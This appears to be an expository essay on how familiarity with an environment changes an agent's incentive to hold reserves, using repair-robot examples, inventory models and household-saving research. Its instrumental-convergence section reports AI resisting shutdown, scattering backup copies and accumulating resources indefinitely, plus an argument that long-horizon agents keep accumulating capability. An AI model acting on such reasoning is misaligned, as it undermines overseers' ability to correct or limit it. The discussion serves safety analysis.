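# How growing familiarity with an environment changes an agent's incentive to hold surplus capability

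## Surplus capability and the two arguments about it

An agent, whether an animal, a household, a firm or a machine, holds surplus capability when it has resources, skills or open options beyond what its current best plan uses. Examples include money in a savings account and a second language that its speaker has no present use for. Agents hold surplus partly because they do not know what they will face. Experience changes what an agent knows, so it may also change how much surplus is worth holding.

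A repair robot starts work in a large office building. It knows it will have to mend doors, pumps and lights, but it has never seen these particular ones and has no plans of the building. The jobs on its list call for twelve tools, but it loads forty. A year later, it has opened every service panel and logged about two thousand repairs, and fifteen of the forty tools never appear in the log. It could leave those fifteen in the basement. It could also keep carrying them, reasoning that the building has a new owner, the lifts are due for replacement, and a year is not very long.

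Human technicians already face this question, which operations researchers call the repair kit problem. In *The Repair Kit Problem Revisited* (1993), Brumelle and Granot treat it as a trade-off between the annual cost of holding parts and tools and a penalty for repairs the technician fails to complete. In *The Repair Kit Problem with positive replenishment lead times* (2017), Prak, Saccani and colleagues used two years of records from 13 engineers who serviced printing equipment around Milan. Each engineer used 511 different items on average, but only about 3.5 per job. By their model, an engineer needs an average stock worth about €16,000 to finish 80 percent of jobs on the first visit, and about €37,000 to finish 99 percent. Their cost figures imply that each extra job finished on the first visit adds about €6 in holding costs between 80 and 95 percent, and about €18 between 95 and 99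 percent, where the extra stock covers the rarest needs.

### Three reasons to hold more than the task needs

A reserve is surplus capability that an agent holds as protection against bad outcomes. A robot's spare battery, for example, goes unused on most days, but it is worth carrying because running flat in a lift shaft is much worse than hauling the battery around. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) models agents that stop for good when their budget reaches zero. Under certain conditions on rewards and budget, such an agent picks whichever action gives it the best chance of survival, whatever the rewards. A reserve can still be sufficient in this model, because an agent with a large enough budget becomes risk-neutral, meaning that it considers only average reward. The budget it needs for this shrinks as the end of its run approaches.

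Option value is the gain from being able to choose later, after learning more. Suppose the building's pumps all come from one of two makers, and each maker's pumps need their own tool set. Bringing a set costs 10 and using the right one earns 30. If the robot thinks both makers are equally likely, bringing one set yields 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5 on average. Bringing both yields 30 − 20 = 10, because the robot can open the first casing and then pick the right set. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth 5, even if the robot is not averse to risk, because the calculation uses only averages. Once the robot is 95 percent sure of the maker, bringing one set yields 18.5 on average, while bringing both still yields 10. Bringing one set is the better choice whenever the robot is more than two-thirds sure of the maker.

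Extra capability can also be used productively. A second arm lets the robot finish more repairs in a day even if it knows exactly which repairs are coming. Strictly speaking, the arm stops being surplus once the robot's plan includes it, but the robot still has an incentive to acquire more capability than today's task requires, and that incentive does not come from uncertainty.

Familiarity may act differently on each of these. A robot that knows its building can carry only enough spare battery for an ordinary bad day. Option value disappears when the robot has nothing left to find out before it chooses. Productive use doesn't depend on the robot's uncertainty, and experience could even strengthen it as the robot discovers more uses for a second arm. An observer therefore cannot conclude that an experienced agent is still uncertain just because it keeps accumulating capability.

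### Noise, ignorance and drift

Noise is randomness in outcomes that remains even when the agent fully understands the environment. If a building's light fittings fail at random at an average rate of two a week, a robot that knows this rate exactly will still face five or more failures in about one week out of nineteen. Ignorance is uncertainty about fixed facts of the environment, which observation can remove. For example, a robot that doesn't know the thread size of the pipe fittings in the basement can find out by looking once. Drift is change in the environment, which makes old observations less informative. When the landlord replaces the lift controllers, a year of notes on the old ones mostly stops being useful.

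Researchers who study human learning make much the same distinctions under other names. Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar (2025), in *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, use the example of a bakery. Its croissants vary a little from day to day, which is noise (they call it "risk"). A customer who has tried one croissant knows little about the average quality. This ignorance (their "estimation uncertainty") shrinks with every visit, then rises sharply when the bakery hires a new pastry chef. They also describe a useful measure, the share of an agent's total uncertainty that more experience could still remove. If the environment is steady, the agent starts out knowing nothing, and every observation is equally noisy, that share is 1/(n + 1) after n observations, or a half after one croissant and a tenth after nine.

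An agent does not automatically know whether it is dealing with noise, ignorance or drift. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011), in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, had people choose repeatedly among six options whose payoff probabilities jumped without warning. When participants knew that jumps would occur, a model that separately tracked all three explained their choices better than simple trial-and-error learning did. Participants who had not been told about the jumps remained unaware of them. An agent in their position can mistake drift for noise and trust old observations it should have discarded.

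What counts as noise also depends on what the agent can observe, and when. A technician who has only a record of past failures has to treat the broken part in the next customer's boiler as random, but if the boiler has a sensor, the technician can look up which part broke before leaving. Rippe and Kiesmüller (2022), in *The added value of advance demand information*, simulated 100 such cases with 100 spare parts each. The more parts had sensors, the less stock the technician needed to finish 90 percent of jobs on the first visit. When fewer than half of the parts had sensors, 15 to 20 percent of the savings came from parts without them, because better availability of the monitored parts let the planner stock fewer of the others and still meet the target.

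### Carrying cost, lead time and horizon

Carrying cost is the burden on an agent, per period, of keeping a unit of unused capability. Prak and colleagues set it at 5 percent of an item's price per year. The carrying cost of a skill is the practice needed to maintain it, and that of a robot's toolbox is mostly weight.

Lead time is how long an agent takes to acquire a capability once it knows of the need. The Milan engineers waited two days for parts from the national warehouse and three for parts from the central European one. Advance warning offsets lead time. Rippe and Kiesmüller cite Hariharan and Zipkin's 1995 finding that a retailer needs less safety stock when customers give earlier notice and more when resupply is slower. An agent that always gets more warning than its lead time has little reason to keep a reserve.

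For a single tool these quantities fit into one line. Carrying it for a week pays if

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the robot needs the tool that week, L is the loss from not having it on the spot, and c is the carrying cost. With c = 1 and L = 50, the tool earns its place whenever p is above 2 percent. Learning changes p. Lead time changes L, because a robot that can fetch a tool within the hour loses little by leaving it behind.

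An agent's horizon is how far ahead it looks when making choices. Modellers often express it through a discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a benefit once for each period of delay. If a period is a month, a benefit ten months away counts for β¹⁰ of its full value, which is 35 percent at β = 0.9 and 90 percent at β = 0.99. The robot with the higher β therefore has a much stronger reason to buy a tool now for use next winter.

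### Instrumental convergence

In AI safety, the question of surplus is part of a larger one about instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as resources and survival. Omohundro (2008), a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include protecting themselves, acquiring resources and using them efficiently. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, takes its central example from his paper: "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources", namely space, time, matter and free energy. Omohundro's illustration in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) was a chess robot that resists being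 switched off because it could then play no more chess. His later *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) extends self-protection to spare copies, which a system would scatter so that losing any one matters less.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. People have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, for example, but nobody calls this a drive. On resources, Bostrom went further than Omohundro's one sentence. He argued that a superintelligence without rivals would not stop at some modest level, since it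 could always use more matter and energy for faster thinking, backup systems or stronger defences, and acquiring more would become easier as its technology matured.

Defenders of the thesis acknowledge its limits. Arbital's entry notes that a means can help with a goal and still be a bad choice. A $20,000 plane ticket gets a traveller to San Francisco, but so does a $400 one. A tool that would help a robot only if it happened to need it can likewise be a bad choice. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, which others have tried to establish through theorems about power-seeking. But he doubts how useful the claim is for prediction, because one often cannot tell which options would give an agent more power without knowing its goals. He expects it to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of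 near-absolute power.

Bostrom's formulation covers different goals and situations but leaves out how long the agent has been in its situation, which could matter a good deal for safety. As Tarsney lays out the case for catastrophic risk, agents tend to seek power by default, it is hard to be sure before deployment that training has removed this tendency, and a very capable agent could do harm by acting on it. If the incentive to accumulate surplus capability fades with experience, the danger from this tendency is greatest early on. If the incentive lasts or grows, an agent that looks modest in a short test may keep accumulating capability through a long deployment.

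### The familiarity argument and the persistence argument

Two arguments give opposite answers to the question of how growing familiarity with an environment changes an agent's incentive to hold surplus capability. No single text contrasts them. The parts of the first come from work on inventories, household saving and biological specialization, and the parts of the second come from work on learning in changing environments and the motivation of advanced AI.

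The familiarity argument holds that an agent has less and less reason to keep surplus capability as it learns:

1. An agent keeps reserves and open options because it does not know which demands it will face.
2. In an environment whose structure is stable, observation removes ignorance, so each period of experience narrows the range of demands that the agent has to plan for.
3. Noise remains, but an experienced agent knows how large it is and can hold just the reserve that it calls for.
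4. Surplus has a carrying cost, and breadth often costs performance as well, since equipment that copes with everything tends to do each thing less well.
5. As the agent learns, more and more of its surplus therefore costs more than it can expect to return, and a rational agent gives up what does not pay.
6. Conclusion: familiarity leads an agent to shed reserves and to specialize, that is, to give up general capability for better performance in the conditions it expects.

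Economists use a version of this reasoning in models of precautionary saving, in which households save more when their future income is riskier. Bostrom gives an example from biology. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its brain, which it then needs less. He applies the same logic to machines. Even a superintelligence without rivals might not develop a technology that it foresees no use for. An agent might also discard part of its goals if storing that part takes a lot of resources relative to the chance that it will ever make a difference.

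The persistence argument holds that an agent with a long enough future never becomes familiar with the things that matter most to its plans:

1. An agent with a long horizon has a stake in outcomes far beyond anything its experience covers.
2. In open-ended deployment the tasks, the surroundings and the other agents keep changing, so drift creates new ignorance while learning removes the old.
3. Some capabilities have a lead time longer than any warning the agent will get, so it must acquire them before it knows that it needs them.
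4. General resources such as money, energy and computing power serve many possible needs, and so they keep their value when the agent cannot say which need will arise.
5. A patient agent gives distant needs nearly full weight, and against these the carrying cost of general resources can be small.
6. Conclusion: however well the agent knows its present surroundings, it has reason to go on accumulating general capability.

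A partly AI-drafted forum essay makes a short version of this case, but Bostrom's footnotes contain a sharper one. He imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specification. Each test would be worth much less than the one before, and would reduce the agent's ignorance without eliminating it. As long as testing sacrifices nothing the agent cares about and no other action promises more, the agent keeps testing and acquiring the means to test.

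The example of Bostrom's paperclip maker assumes that keeping surplus capability uses no resources, and the sea squirt example assumes that the environment stays the same. Neither assumption is safe for the repair robot, because its tools add weight it has to carry and its building has a new owner, who may change it.

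## How learning shrinks a precautionary reserve

The familiarity argument is most likely to hold in an environment that stays the same. Economists have studied a closely related question, household saving, since the 1960s, so they can estimate how much of its reserve an agent gives up as it learns such an environment.

### Why risk makes an agent save

A hypothetical household lives for two periods, expects to earn 100 in each, receives no interest on savings and cares equally about both periods. If it is sure of its second income, it saves nothing. If the second income will instead be either 80 or 120, with equal chances, the average is still 100, so any change in saving must come from the risk.

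The household's decision depends on its marginal utility, the value it puts on one more unit of consumption. Suppose this value falls with the square of consumption (a relative risk aversion of 2). If an extra unit is worth 1 when the household consumes 100, it is worth 1.56 at 80 and 0.69 at 120. These average 1.13, so a unit carried into the uncertain period is worth 13 percent more than a unit spent now, and the household saves. The average is above 1 because marginal utility is convex, meaning it rises more when consumption drops by 20 than it falls when consumption grows by 20. If marginal utility followed a straight line, the average would be 1, and the household would not save more because of the risk, even though it would still dislike it.

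Disliking risk and saving because of risk are therefore separate properties. Leland (1968), in *Saving and Uncertainty*, analysed the second in a two-period model like this one, and in 1990 the economist Miles Kimball named it prudence and gave it a measure, −u′′′/u′′. Here u′′ is the slope of marginal utility and u′′′ is the rate at which that slope changes. Kimball also defined a precautionary premium ψ, the certain cut in future consumption that would raise marginal utility by as much as the risk does:

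u′(c − ψ) = E[u′(c + ε)],

where c is expected consumption, ε is a random error with mean zero and variance σ², and E is the average over its possible values. For small risks, the left side is about u′ − ψu′′ and the right side about u′ + ½σ²u′′′. Setting them equal gives

ψ ≈ ½ × prudence × variance.

With a relative risk aversion of 2, prudence is 3/c, or 0.03 at a consumption of 100. The incomes of 80 and 120 have a standard deviation of 20 and a variance of 400, so the premium is ½ × 0.03 × 400 = 6. The household acts as if its second income were 94 and spreads the loss over the two periods, so it saves about 3. (Without the approximation, the premium is 5.9 and the saving is 2.9.) If the standard deviation halves to 10, the premium falls to 1.5 and the extra saving falls by three-quarters, to 0.75.

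The effect of uncertainty on saving also depends on what is uncertain. Sandmo (1970), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions*, reconciled two earlier remarks by distinguishing risk to future income from risk to the savings themselves. Kenneth Boulding was discussing income risk when he expected a man with a safe job to save less than a man with an uncertain one. Alfred Marshall was discussing risk to savings when he blamed the thriftlessness of earlier times on insecurity, since a stronger man might take what a peasant had saved. Sandmo proved that riskier income raises saving if people become less averse to gambles on future consumption as they shift consumption from the present to the future. Riskier savings have no such clear effect, because they increase a person's need for protection against a poor future but also put each extra unit saved at risk.

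Suppose a household has 100 now, no later income, and savings that are equally likely to gain or lose 20 percent. If its savings were sure to hold their value, it would save 50. With the risk, it saves 50.5 if its relative risk aversion is 2 and 49.7 if it is one half. At a relative risk aversion of 1, the risk doesn't change how much it saves. So an agent that learns its store is safer than it thought may hold more or less, depending on its risk aversion. A repair robot that discovers its workload is steadier than it feared needs fewer spares, but if it discovers that thieves rarely visit the basement where it keeps them, it might keep more or fewer.

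### What learning removes

Suppose the robot uses sealant in amounts that vary around a fixed weekly mean. It knows that the noise has a standard deviation s of 10 units, but it starts with no idea of the mean. After n weeks, it takes the average of its observations as its estimate, and this estimate has a variance of s²/n. Next week's use will also differ from the true mean, with a variance of s². One error comes from past weeks and the other from the week ahead, so they are independent, and the variance of the robot's forecast is their sum:

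s² + s²/n = s²(1 + 1/n).

The s² term is the variance due to noise, and s²/n is the variance due to the robot's uncertainty about its average use. If the robot carries two standard deviations more than it expects to use, its reserve shrinks as follows.

| Weeks observed | Variance from noise | Variance from ignorance | Standard deviation of forecast | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 14.1 | 28.3 |
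| 4 | 100 | 25 | 11.2 | 22.4 |
| 25 | 100 | 4 | 10.2 | 20.4 |
| No limit | 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

The reserve shrinks most in the early weeks. After its first week, the robot gives up 8.3 more units in total, 5.9 of them by week four. The reserve never goes below 20, so even perfect familiarity removes less than a third of what the robot held after one week. A robot with some prior knowledge starts with a smaller reserve. If the manufacturer's manual is as informative as four weeks of observation, the robot begins at 22.4 and can give up at most 2.4 units.

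Learning cuts the household's saving more deeply because the precautionary premium depends on the variance, not the standard deviation. With the same noise and a consumption of 100, the premium after n observations is 1.5 × (1 + 1/n), which falls from 3 after one observation toward 1.5 as n grows. Similarly, when the standard deviation drops from 20 to 10, the variance drops from 400 to 100, because learning removes the 300 that came from ignorance and leaves the 100 that came from noise.

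Businesses often leave out the part of the reserve that covers error in their demand estimates. In *On the Calculation of Safety Stocks when Demand is Forecasted* (2017), Prak, Teunter and Syntetos show that a common procedure estimates average demand and then sets the safety stock as though the estimate were exact. For a lead time of one period, the correct safety stock is 41 percent higher than the procedure gives after one observation, 12 percent higher after four, 4 percent after twelve and 1 percent after 52. Across the methods and settings they compared, traditional calculations could leave safety stocks up to 30 percent too low.

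Longer lead times make ignorance more important. While the robot waits L weeks for a delivery, the noise in different weeks partly cancels out, but any error in its estimate of the mean repeats every week. The variance over the whole wait is

Ls² + L²s²/n = Ls²(1 + L/n).

The correction therefore depends on the number of observations relative to the lead time. With four observations, it is 12 percent for a lead time of one period but 32 percent for a lead time of three. An agent that has to order far ahead needs a longer record before it can safely reduce its stock. Planners who average only recent periods, because they doubt that the mean is constant, keep n small, so the ignorance term never disappears.

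So far the robot has known how large the noise is, as the familiarity argument assumes an experienced agent does. A newcomer has to estimate the noise from the same few observations and could be badly wrong. Suppose demand follows a normal distribution and the robot's first five observations have a standard deviation of 10. To be as safe as before, it needs a multiple of 2.87 standard deviations (from Student's t-distribution, which statisticians use for small samples) and so a reserve of 31.4 instead of 21.9. After 21 observations with the same standard deviation, it needs 21.8 instead of 20.5. Learning how large the noise is therefore makes the reserve shrink more early on, but doesn't lower the minimum reserve the robot eventually needs.

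### Carrying cost and the size of the reserve

The multiple of two was arbitrary. The newsvendor model, a standard tool for deciding how much to stock before demand is known, gives a way to calculate the amount instead. A newsvendor who buys one paper too few loses the profit on a sale, and one who buys one too many loses what it cost. The vendor should keep adding papers until the expected loss from the next one exceeds the expected gain.

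Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare apply this to Christmas ornaments that cost a shop $55, sell for $80 before Christmas, and go for $40 in January. An unsold ornament loses $15 and a missed sale loses $25, so one more ornament is worth ordering only if the chance of selling it before Christmas is above 15/(15 + 25), or 37.5 percent. In the example, demand will be 5, 6, 7 or 8, with probabilities of 20, 25, 30 and 25 percent. The seventh ornament has a 55 percent chance of selling and the eighth only 25 percent, so the shop should order seven. Put generally, as in *Notes on the Newsvendor Model*, the best order makes the probability of meeting all demand equal to

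shortage cost / (shortage cost + cost of a leftover unit).

This is the earlier rule for a single tool, p × L > c, applied one unit at a time, where L is again the loss from not having the tool and c is its carrying cost. The robot incurs c whether or not it uses the unit, so it should add units as long as the chance of needing the next one exceeds c/L. With normally distributed demand and a noise of 10, this rule gives the following reserves.

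| Loss from a shortage, as a multiple of carrying cost | Standard deviations to hold | Reserve after one observation | Reserve with the mean fully known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.28 | 18.1 | 12.8 |
| 44 | 2.00 | 28.3 | 20.0 |
| 100 | 2.33 | 32.9 | 23.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 43.7 | 30.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 67.2 | 47.5 |

A multiple of two is right when the loss from a shortage is about 44 times the carrying cost of a unit. Learning removes the same fraction of the reserve in every row, but a fall in carrying cost can offset that reduction. If the robot learns its average use exactly while carrying cost falls from 1/44 to 1/1,000 of the shortage loss, its reserve rises from 28.3 to 30.9.

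As carrying cost approaches zero, the right multiple keeps growing, though slowly. At zero, the agent loses nothing by keeping what it already has, however unlikely the agent is to need it. This may be true of only some of a robot's capabilities. After a year in the building, the robot has good reason to put down a heavy pipe cutter it never uses, but almost no reason to delete the repair manual for a pump it has never seen.

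When carrying cost is high, learning can increase what an agent holds relative to what it expects to use. If c is more than half of L, the best stock is smaller than expected demand, and uncertainty lowers it further. With c at three-quarters of L, a robot with one observation should hold 9.5 units less than its estimate of the mean, and this gap shrinks to 6.7 units once it knows the mean exactly. Uncertainty increases the reserve only when c is less than half of L.

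### Why some learning takes decades

The robot could shed its reserve early partly because it was learning an average level, which can be estimated quickly. A rate of growth takes longer to estimate because small differences in growth have little effect at first and a very large effect later.

If a household's income rises each year by an unknown average amount plus a random, permanent shock with variance s², then after n years of observation its forecast of income h years ahead has variance hs² + h²s²/n, the same expression as for the robot waiting for a delivery. With a 10-year record and a 30-year forecast, future shocks contribute 30s² and not knowing the average contributes 90s². *Precautionary savings and wealth accumulation with parameter uncertainty and learning* (Sampson, 1994) studies saving under this kind of income process and finds that not knowing the growth term raises uncertainty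 about future income by an order of magnitude. In a plausible calibration, the wealth people accumulate because they don't know the growth term could exceed the wealth they hold against future shocks, which other work had put at up to 60 percent of all US wealth.

Guvenen's *Learning Your Earning* (2005) models how workers learn about their income prospects over a working life. Workers differ in both the starting level and the growth rate of their income, but they see only their total income each year. They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which combines their earlier beliefs with how well each possibility predicted the latest year's income. His estimates for US workers imply that growth rates vary across people with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points a year. An extra 2 points of growth raises the first year's income by only 2 percent, well within the range of ordinary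 shocks, but after forty years it makes income more than twice what it would otherwise have been.

Workers in the model therefore learn their income level much faster than their income growth rate. When Guvenen gave them substantial initial uncertainty about the level, with a variance of 0.20, the first year's income reduced it to 0.054. But between the ages of 25 and 35, they resolve only 26 percent of the uncertainty about income at retirement that comes from not knowing their own income profile. At 45, this uncertainty still has a variance of about 0.22, compared with 0.045 from future shocks. Shocks slow learning further because they fade gradually, so a run of good years can look like a high growth rate.

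These figures assume that workers start out knowing no more about their prospects than a statistician with the same data. Guvenen inferred from how consumption inequality grows with age that workers can predict about 40 percent of the variation in growth rates when they start work. They therefore have less to learn than the figures suggest, but they still can't predict most of the variation.

*Optimal Consumption and Asset Allocation with Unknown Income Growth* (Wang, 2009) models a person whose income grows at either a high or a low rate, and who gradually learns which from past income. A bad year lowers the person's current income and also makes the low rate seem more likely, which lowers the income they expect in every later year. A prudent person saves against both losses. If the growth rate is fixed, the extra saving against the second loss is larger when the person is unsure of the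 rate and zero once they are certain.

In Wang's model, noisier income increases ordinary precautionary saving but reduces saving against changes in beliefs, because each year's income is less informative and beliefs move less. With Wang's main figures, a gap of 3 percent between the two possible growth rates and an income volatility of 40 percent, a person who thinks both rates equally likely typically shifts that belief by about 2 percentage points in a year. At a volatility of 10 percent, the shift would be about 7.5 points. Although noise weakens the learning motive at any given belief, it also makes the motive last longer, since the person takes longer to become certain. If the growth rate itself can change, the person never becomes certain and the extra saving never ends.

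Wang's formulas rely on a utility function in which wealth has no effect on how people respond to risk. A rich person in his model saves as much against a given risk as a poor one. This makes the mechanism easier to isolate, but it also prevents the model from showing how an existing reserve changes the incentive to add to it.

### A household that learns how long recessions last

In *Optimal Savings under Transition Uncertainty and Learning Dynamics*, Ma and Zhang (2026) account for the effect of wealth and track a household's reserve from the start of learning until long afterward. Each month, the household knows whether the economy is in expansion or recession, but not how likely each state is to continue. It considers two possibilities for these likelihoods.

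| Chance that the current state lasts another month | Expansion | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable economy | 80% | 70% |
| Persistent economy | 98.55% | 90.32% |

Ma and Zhang estimated the second row from the official US recession record between January 1947 and January 2026, and used its values as the true ones in their simulations. With those values, expansions last 69 months on average, compared with 5 months in the unstable economy. The household has a relative risk aversion of 2, discounts the future by 5 percent a year and keeps 40 percent of its savings in risky assets. Returns are low enough, relative to its impatience, that it does not accumulate wealth without limit.

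Each month the household updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts in an expansion and thinks both economies equally likely. It puts the chance that the expansion will end next month at 10.7 percent, while the true chance is 1.45 percent. Every further month of expansion multiplies the odds of the unstable economy by 0.80/0.9855, or about 0.81. After twelve months, the household gives the unstable economy a probability of only 7.6 percent. If a recession then begins, the odds rise in a single month by a factor of 0.20/0.0145, or almost 14, and the probability returns to 53 percent, slightly above where it started.

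Ma and Zhang compared learning households with households that knew the truth from the start, averaging over 50,000 simulated paths. In the first month, the learning households consumed 12.4 percent less under one set of initial beliefs and 17.2 percent less under another, and they saved the difference. As their beliefs approached the truth, this motive to save faded and the gap in consumption narrowed. Their savings stayed higher than the informed households' savings, however, and this extra wealth eventually let them consume more. Their consumption was more volatile early on, when a few months of data could change their beliefs sharply. Later it became less volatile than the informed households' consumption, because their extra wealth absorbed the shocks.

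In an expansion, doubt about how long conditions would last made every household cut its consumption. In a recession, richer households still spent less than informed ones, but the poorest spent slightly more, because an unstable economy would recover sooner. The same ignorance can therefore shrink one agent's reserve and enlarge another's, depending on whether a change would help or hurt that agent.

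The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Ma and Zhang set the lasting part of income in a recession at less than 1 percent of its level in an expansion, so that a model with only two states could match the overall variation in US household incomes. Few real households face a drop that large, and it makes a mistaken belief about recessions very harmful. The unstable economy is also both riskier and poorer than the persistent one. It spends 40 percent of its time in recession, compared with 13 percent, so its average income is about 31 percent lower. Part of the early saving is therefore ordinary saving for a poorer future, which even a household with no prudence would do.

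The simulated households also learned good news, because they had feared an unstable economy and found a persistent one. If the economy had been unstable, experience would have confirmed their fears and given them more reason to save, even as they became less uncertain. Learning should shrink a reserve on average across all the environments an agent might be in, but in any particular environment the agent may discover that its initial reserve was too small.

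### Why a reserve can outlast its motive

In Ma and Zhang's model, the motive to save faded before the savings did. The amount an agent holds results from its past decisions, so it can exceed what the agent now wants to hold. Once the learning household knows the truth, it follows the same spending rule as the informed one but starts with more wealth. It spends the excess gradually because it prefers to spread the gain over time rather than have one lavish month followed by ordinary ones. If it spent 1 percent of the remaining excess each month and earned no interest, half would be left after 69 months, almost six years.

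The higher path of wealth seems unlikely to be permanent for a household of this kind, though Ma and Zhang describe it that way. In their model, consumption rises with wealth, so the richer household spends more each month, and with these returns the wealth gap should eventually close. But spending can close the gap far more slowly than the household learns. Whether an agent is adding to its reserve is therefore a better sign of a continuing precautionary motive than the size of the reserve.

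Tools, skills and factories can stay in place longer still, because getting rid of them often recovers only part of what they cost. Economists use the word hysteresis for an effect that remains after its cause has gone. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, noted that firms wait to invest until the price of their product is well above its long-run average cost. He also noted that, once in business, they keep operating at a loss for long periods, even at prices substantially below their average variable cost. He explained both habits by comparing an investment to a financial option. A firm that leaves the market gives up the chance to profit if prices recover, unless it pays the cost of entering again.

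The repair robot could face the same problem. Suppose it bought a pump analyser for 100 when the building had many old pumps, which the owner has since replaced. The robot could now sell the analyser for 20. There is an even chance that the owner will install other machines next year that would make the analyser worth 60, and otherwise the robot will have no use for it. Storing it until then costs 15. If the robot had to choose now between selling the analyser and keeping it for good, keeping it would be worth 0.5 × 60 − 15 = 15, so it should sell. But it can also wait, and sell the analyser for 20 next year if the machines do not come. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 − 15 = 25, so the robot should keep it for now.

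A second robot with the same knowledge but no analyser would not buy one for 100, since even if news of the machines were certain, the analyser would be worth only 60. Both robots have equally good reasons for their choices, and they carry different tools because of what the first one used to believe. Whether the first robot sells depends on next year's news. If it learns instead that the analyser will have small but steady uses worth 30 in total, after storage costs, it should keep the analyser permanently, although it would never have bought one at that value.

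## When an agent should give up flexibility to specialize

The robot kept its pump analyser for its option value, not as insurance against a bad year. Even an agent indifferent to risk will give something up to keep a choice open if it expects to learn more before it must choose and what it learns could change its choice. Specializing removes that choice, so whether to specialize depends on both what the agent knows now and what it still expects to learn.

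### Option value without risk aversion

In 1964 Burton Weisbrod introduced the term "option value" for the extra worth of keeping a good available when future demand or supply is uncertain. Later work traced that extra worth to risk aversion. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher derived a different value for a planner with no aversion to risk. Their planner decides whether to develop a wilderness. The development is irreversible and the wilderness's exact worth is uncertain, but the planner may learn more about it later. A planner who ignores the prospect of learning undervalues preservation, and Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount quasi-option value. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) reviews their argument and the work that followed from it. Claude Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, which Jones and Ostroy later cited, also appeared in 1974.

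Graham-Tomasi's example is tropical rainforest. The prospect of better research into the value of standing forests is a reason to log less today, even though the research might show they are worth less than people now believe. In that case the planner can still log them later.

In *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, Jones and Ostroy (1984) extended the idea from wilderness to any series of decisions, including the decision to hold cash. They defined one position as more flexible than another if the agent can reach more new positions from it at any given cost. They related the value of flexibility to how much information the agent expects to receive, which they preferred to describe as how variable its beliefs are. An agent that is nearly sure expects its beliefs to change very little. For example, a cue that is right three times out of four changes a belief held at 50 percent by an average of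 25 percentage points, one held at 90 percent by 9 points, and one held at 99 percent by only 1 point.

Only some kinds of uncertainty create option value. Rasmusen, an economist writing about firms, separates uncertainty about a project's value from noise in its cash flow. Uncertainty about value is good for a firm that can abandon the project, since the firm keeps the gains if the project turns out well and escapes most of the losses if it doesn't. Noise is bad because it makes it harder to learn when to abandon the project. In the terms used for the repair robot, option value comes from ignorance that the agent expects to lose in time to act, and noise delays that learning.

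### The specialist and the generalist

Suppose the machinery in the robot's building is either all hydraulic or all electric, and the robot doesn't know which. It can permanently rebuild itself for one kind. It then earns 10 per period if it chose the right kind and 0 if it chose the wrong one. If it stays a generalist, it earns 7 per period either way. The robot is indifferent to risk and gives every period equal weight.

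If the robot expects no news, a conversion that has probability p of being right earns 10p per period on average. It should specialize when 10p > 7, that is, when its confidence exceeds 0.70. The number of periods makes no difference, because the comparison is the same in every period.

Now suppose the robot will learn the truth for certain after the first period. If it waits, it earns 7 now and 10 in each later period, since it can then convert correctly. Compared with waiting, specializing at once gains 3 in the first period if the robot is right. If it is wrong, it loses 7 in the first period and 10 in every later one. With N later periods, it should specialize at once only if

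p × 3 > (1 − p) × (7 + 10N).

With one later period the threshold is 0.85, and with nine it is 0.97. A robot that is 90 percent sure should therefore convert immediately in the first case but wait in the second, because a mistake would last longer.

The example also gives a figure for quasi-option value. At a confidence of 0.80 with one later period, specializing at once earns 16 on average. Waiting earns 17 if the robot uses the news, but only 7 + 8 = 15 if it ignores the news and converts in the second period regardless. The difference of 2 is the quasi-option value. Graham-Tomasi defines this value as a tax. Here, a charge of 2 on converting in the first period would lead a robot that ignored the news to make the same first-period choice as one that used it. At a confidence of 0.90 the right charge is 1, and at 0.95 it is 0.5.

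News is seldom certain. The thresholds below apply when the robot receives a single report after the first period and nothing after that.

| Chance that the report is right | Threshold with one later period | Threshold with nine later periods |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 55% | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 75% | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 95% | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 100% | 0.85 | 0.97 |

In this example, familiarity raises the robot's confidence and lowers the confidence it needs before converting, because a robot that has already read most of the useful reports has fewer left to wait for. The lower threshold can justify converting even when the robot has become no surer of the machinery. A robot at 0.80 that expects certain news should wait, but if it learns that the news will never come, it should convert at once, with its confidence still at 0.80.

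Once an agent is confident enough, further news may have no value. For example, a robot might be 90 percent sure and expect one more report that is 75 percent reliable. If the report contradicts its belief, its confidence falls to 75 percent, which is still above the 70 percent it needs to convert. It would convert either way, so it has no reason to wait for the report.

More often, an agent learns gradually. Suppose the robot has ten periods, starts at 50 percent confidence, and receives a 75 percent reliable cue at the end of each period it works. Working backwards from the last period gives the best rule. From the third period to the ninth, the robot should convert as soon as one kind of machinery is two cues ahead, which means 90 percent confidence. If neither is ever two ahead, it should follow whichever is ahead in the last period. With this rule it earns an average of about 84, compared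 with 70 if it stays a generalist throughout.

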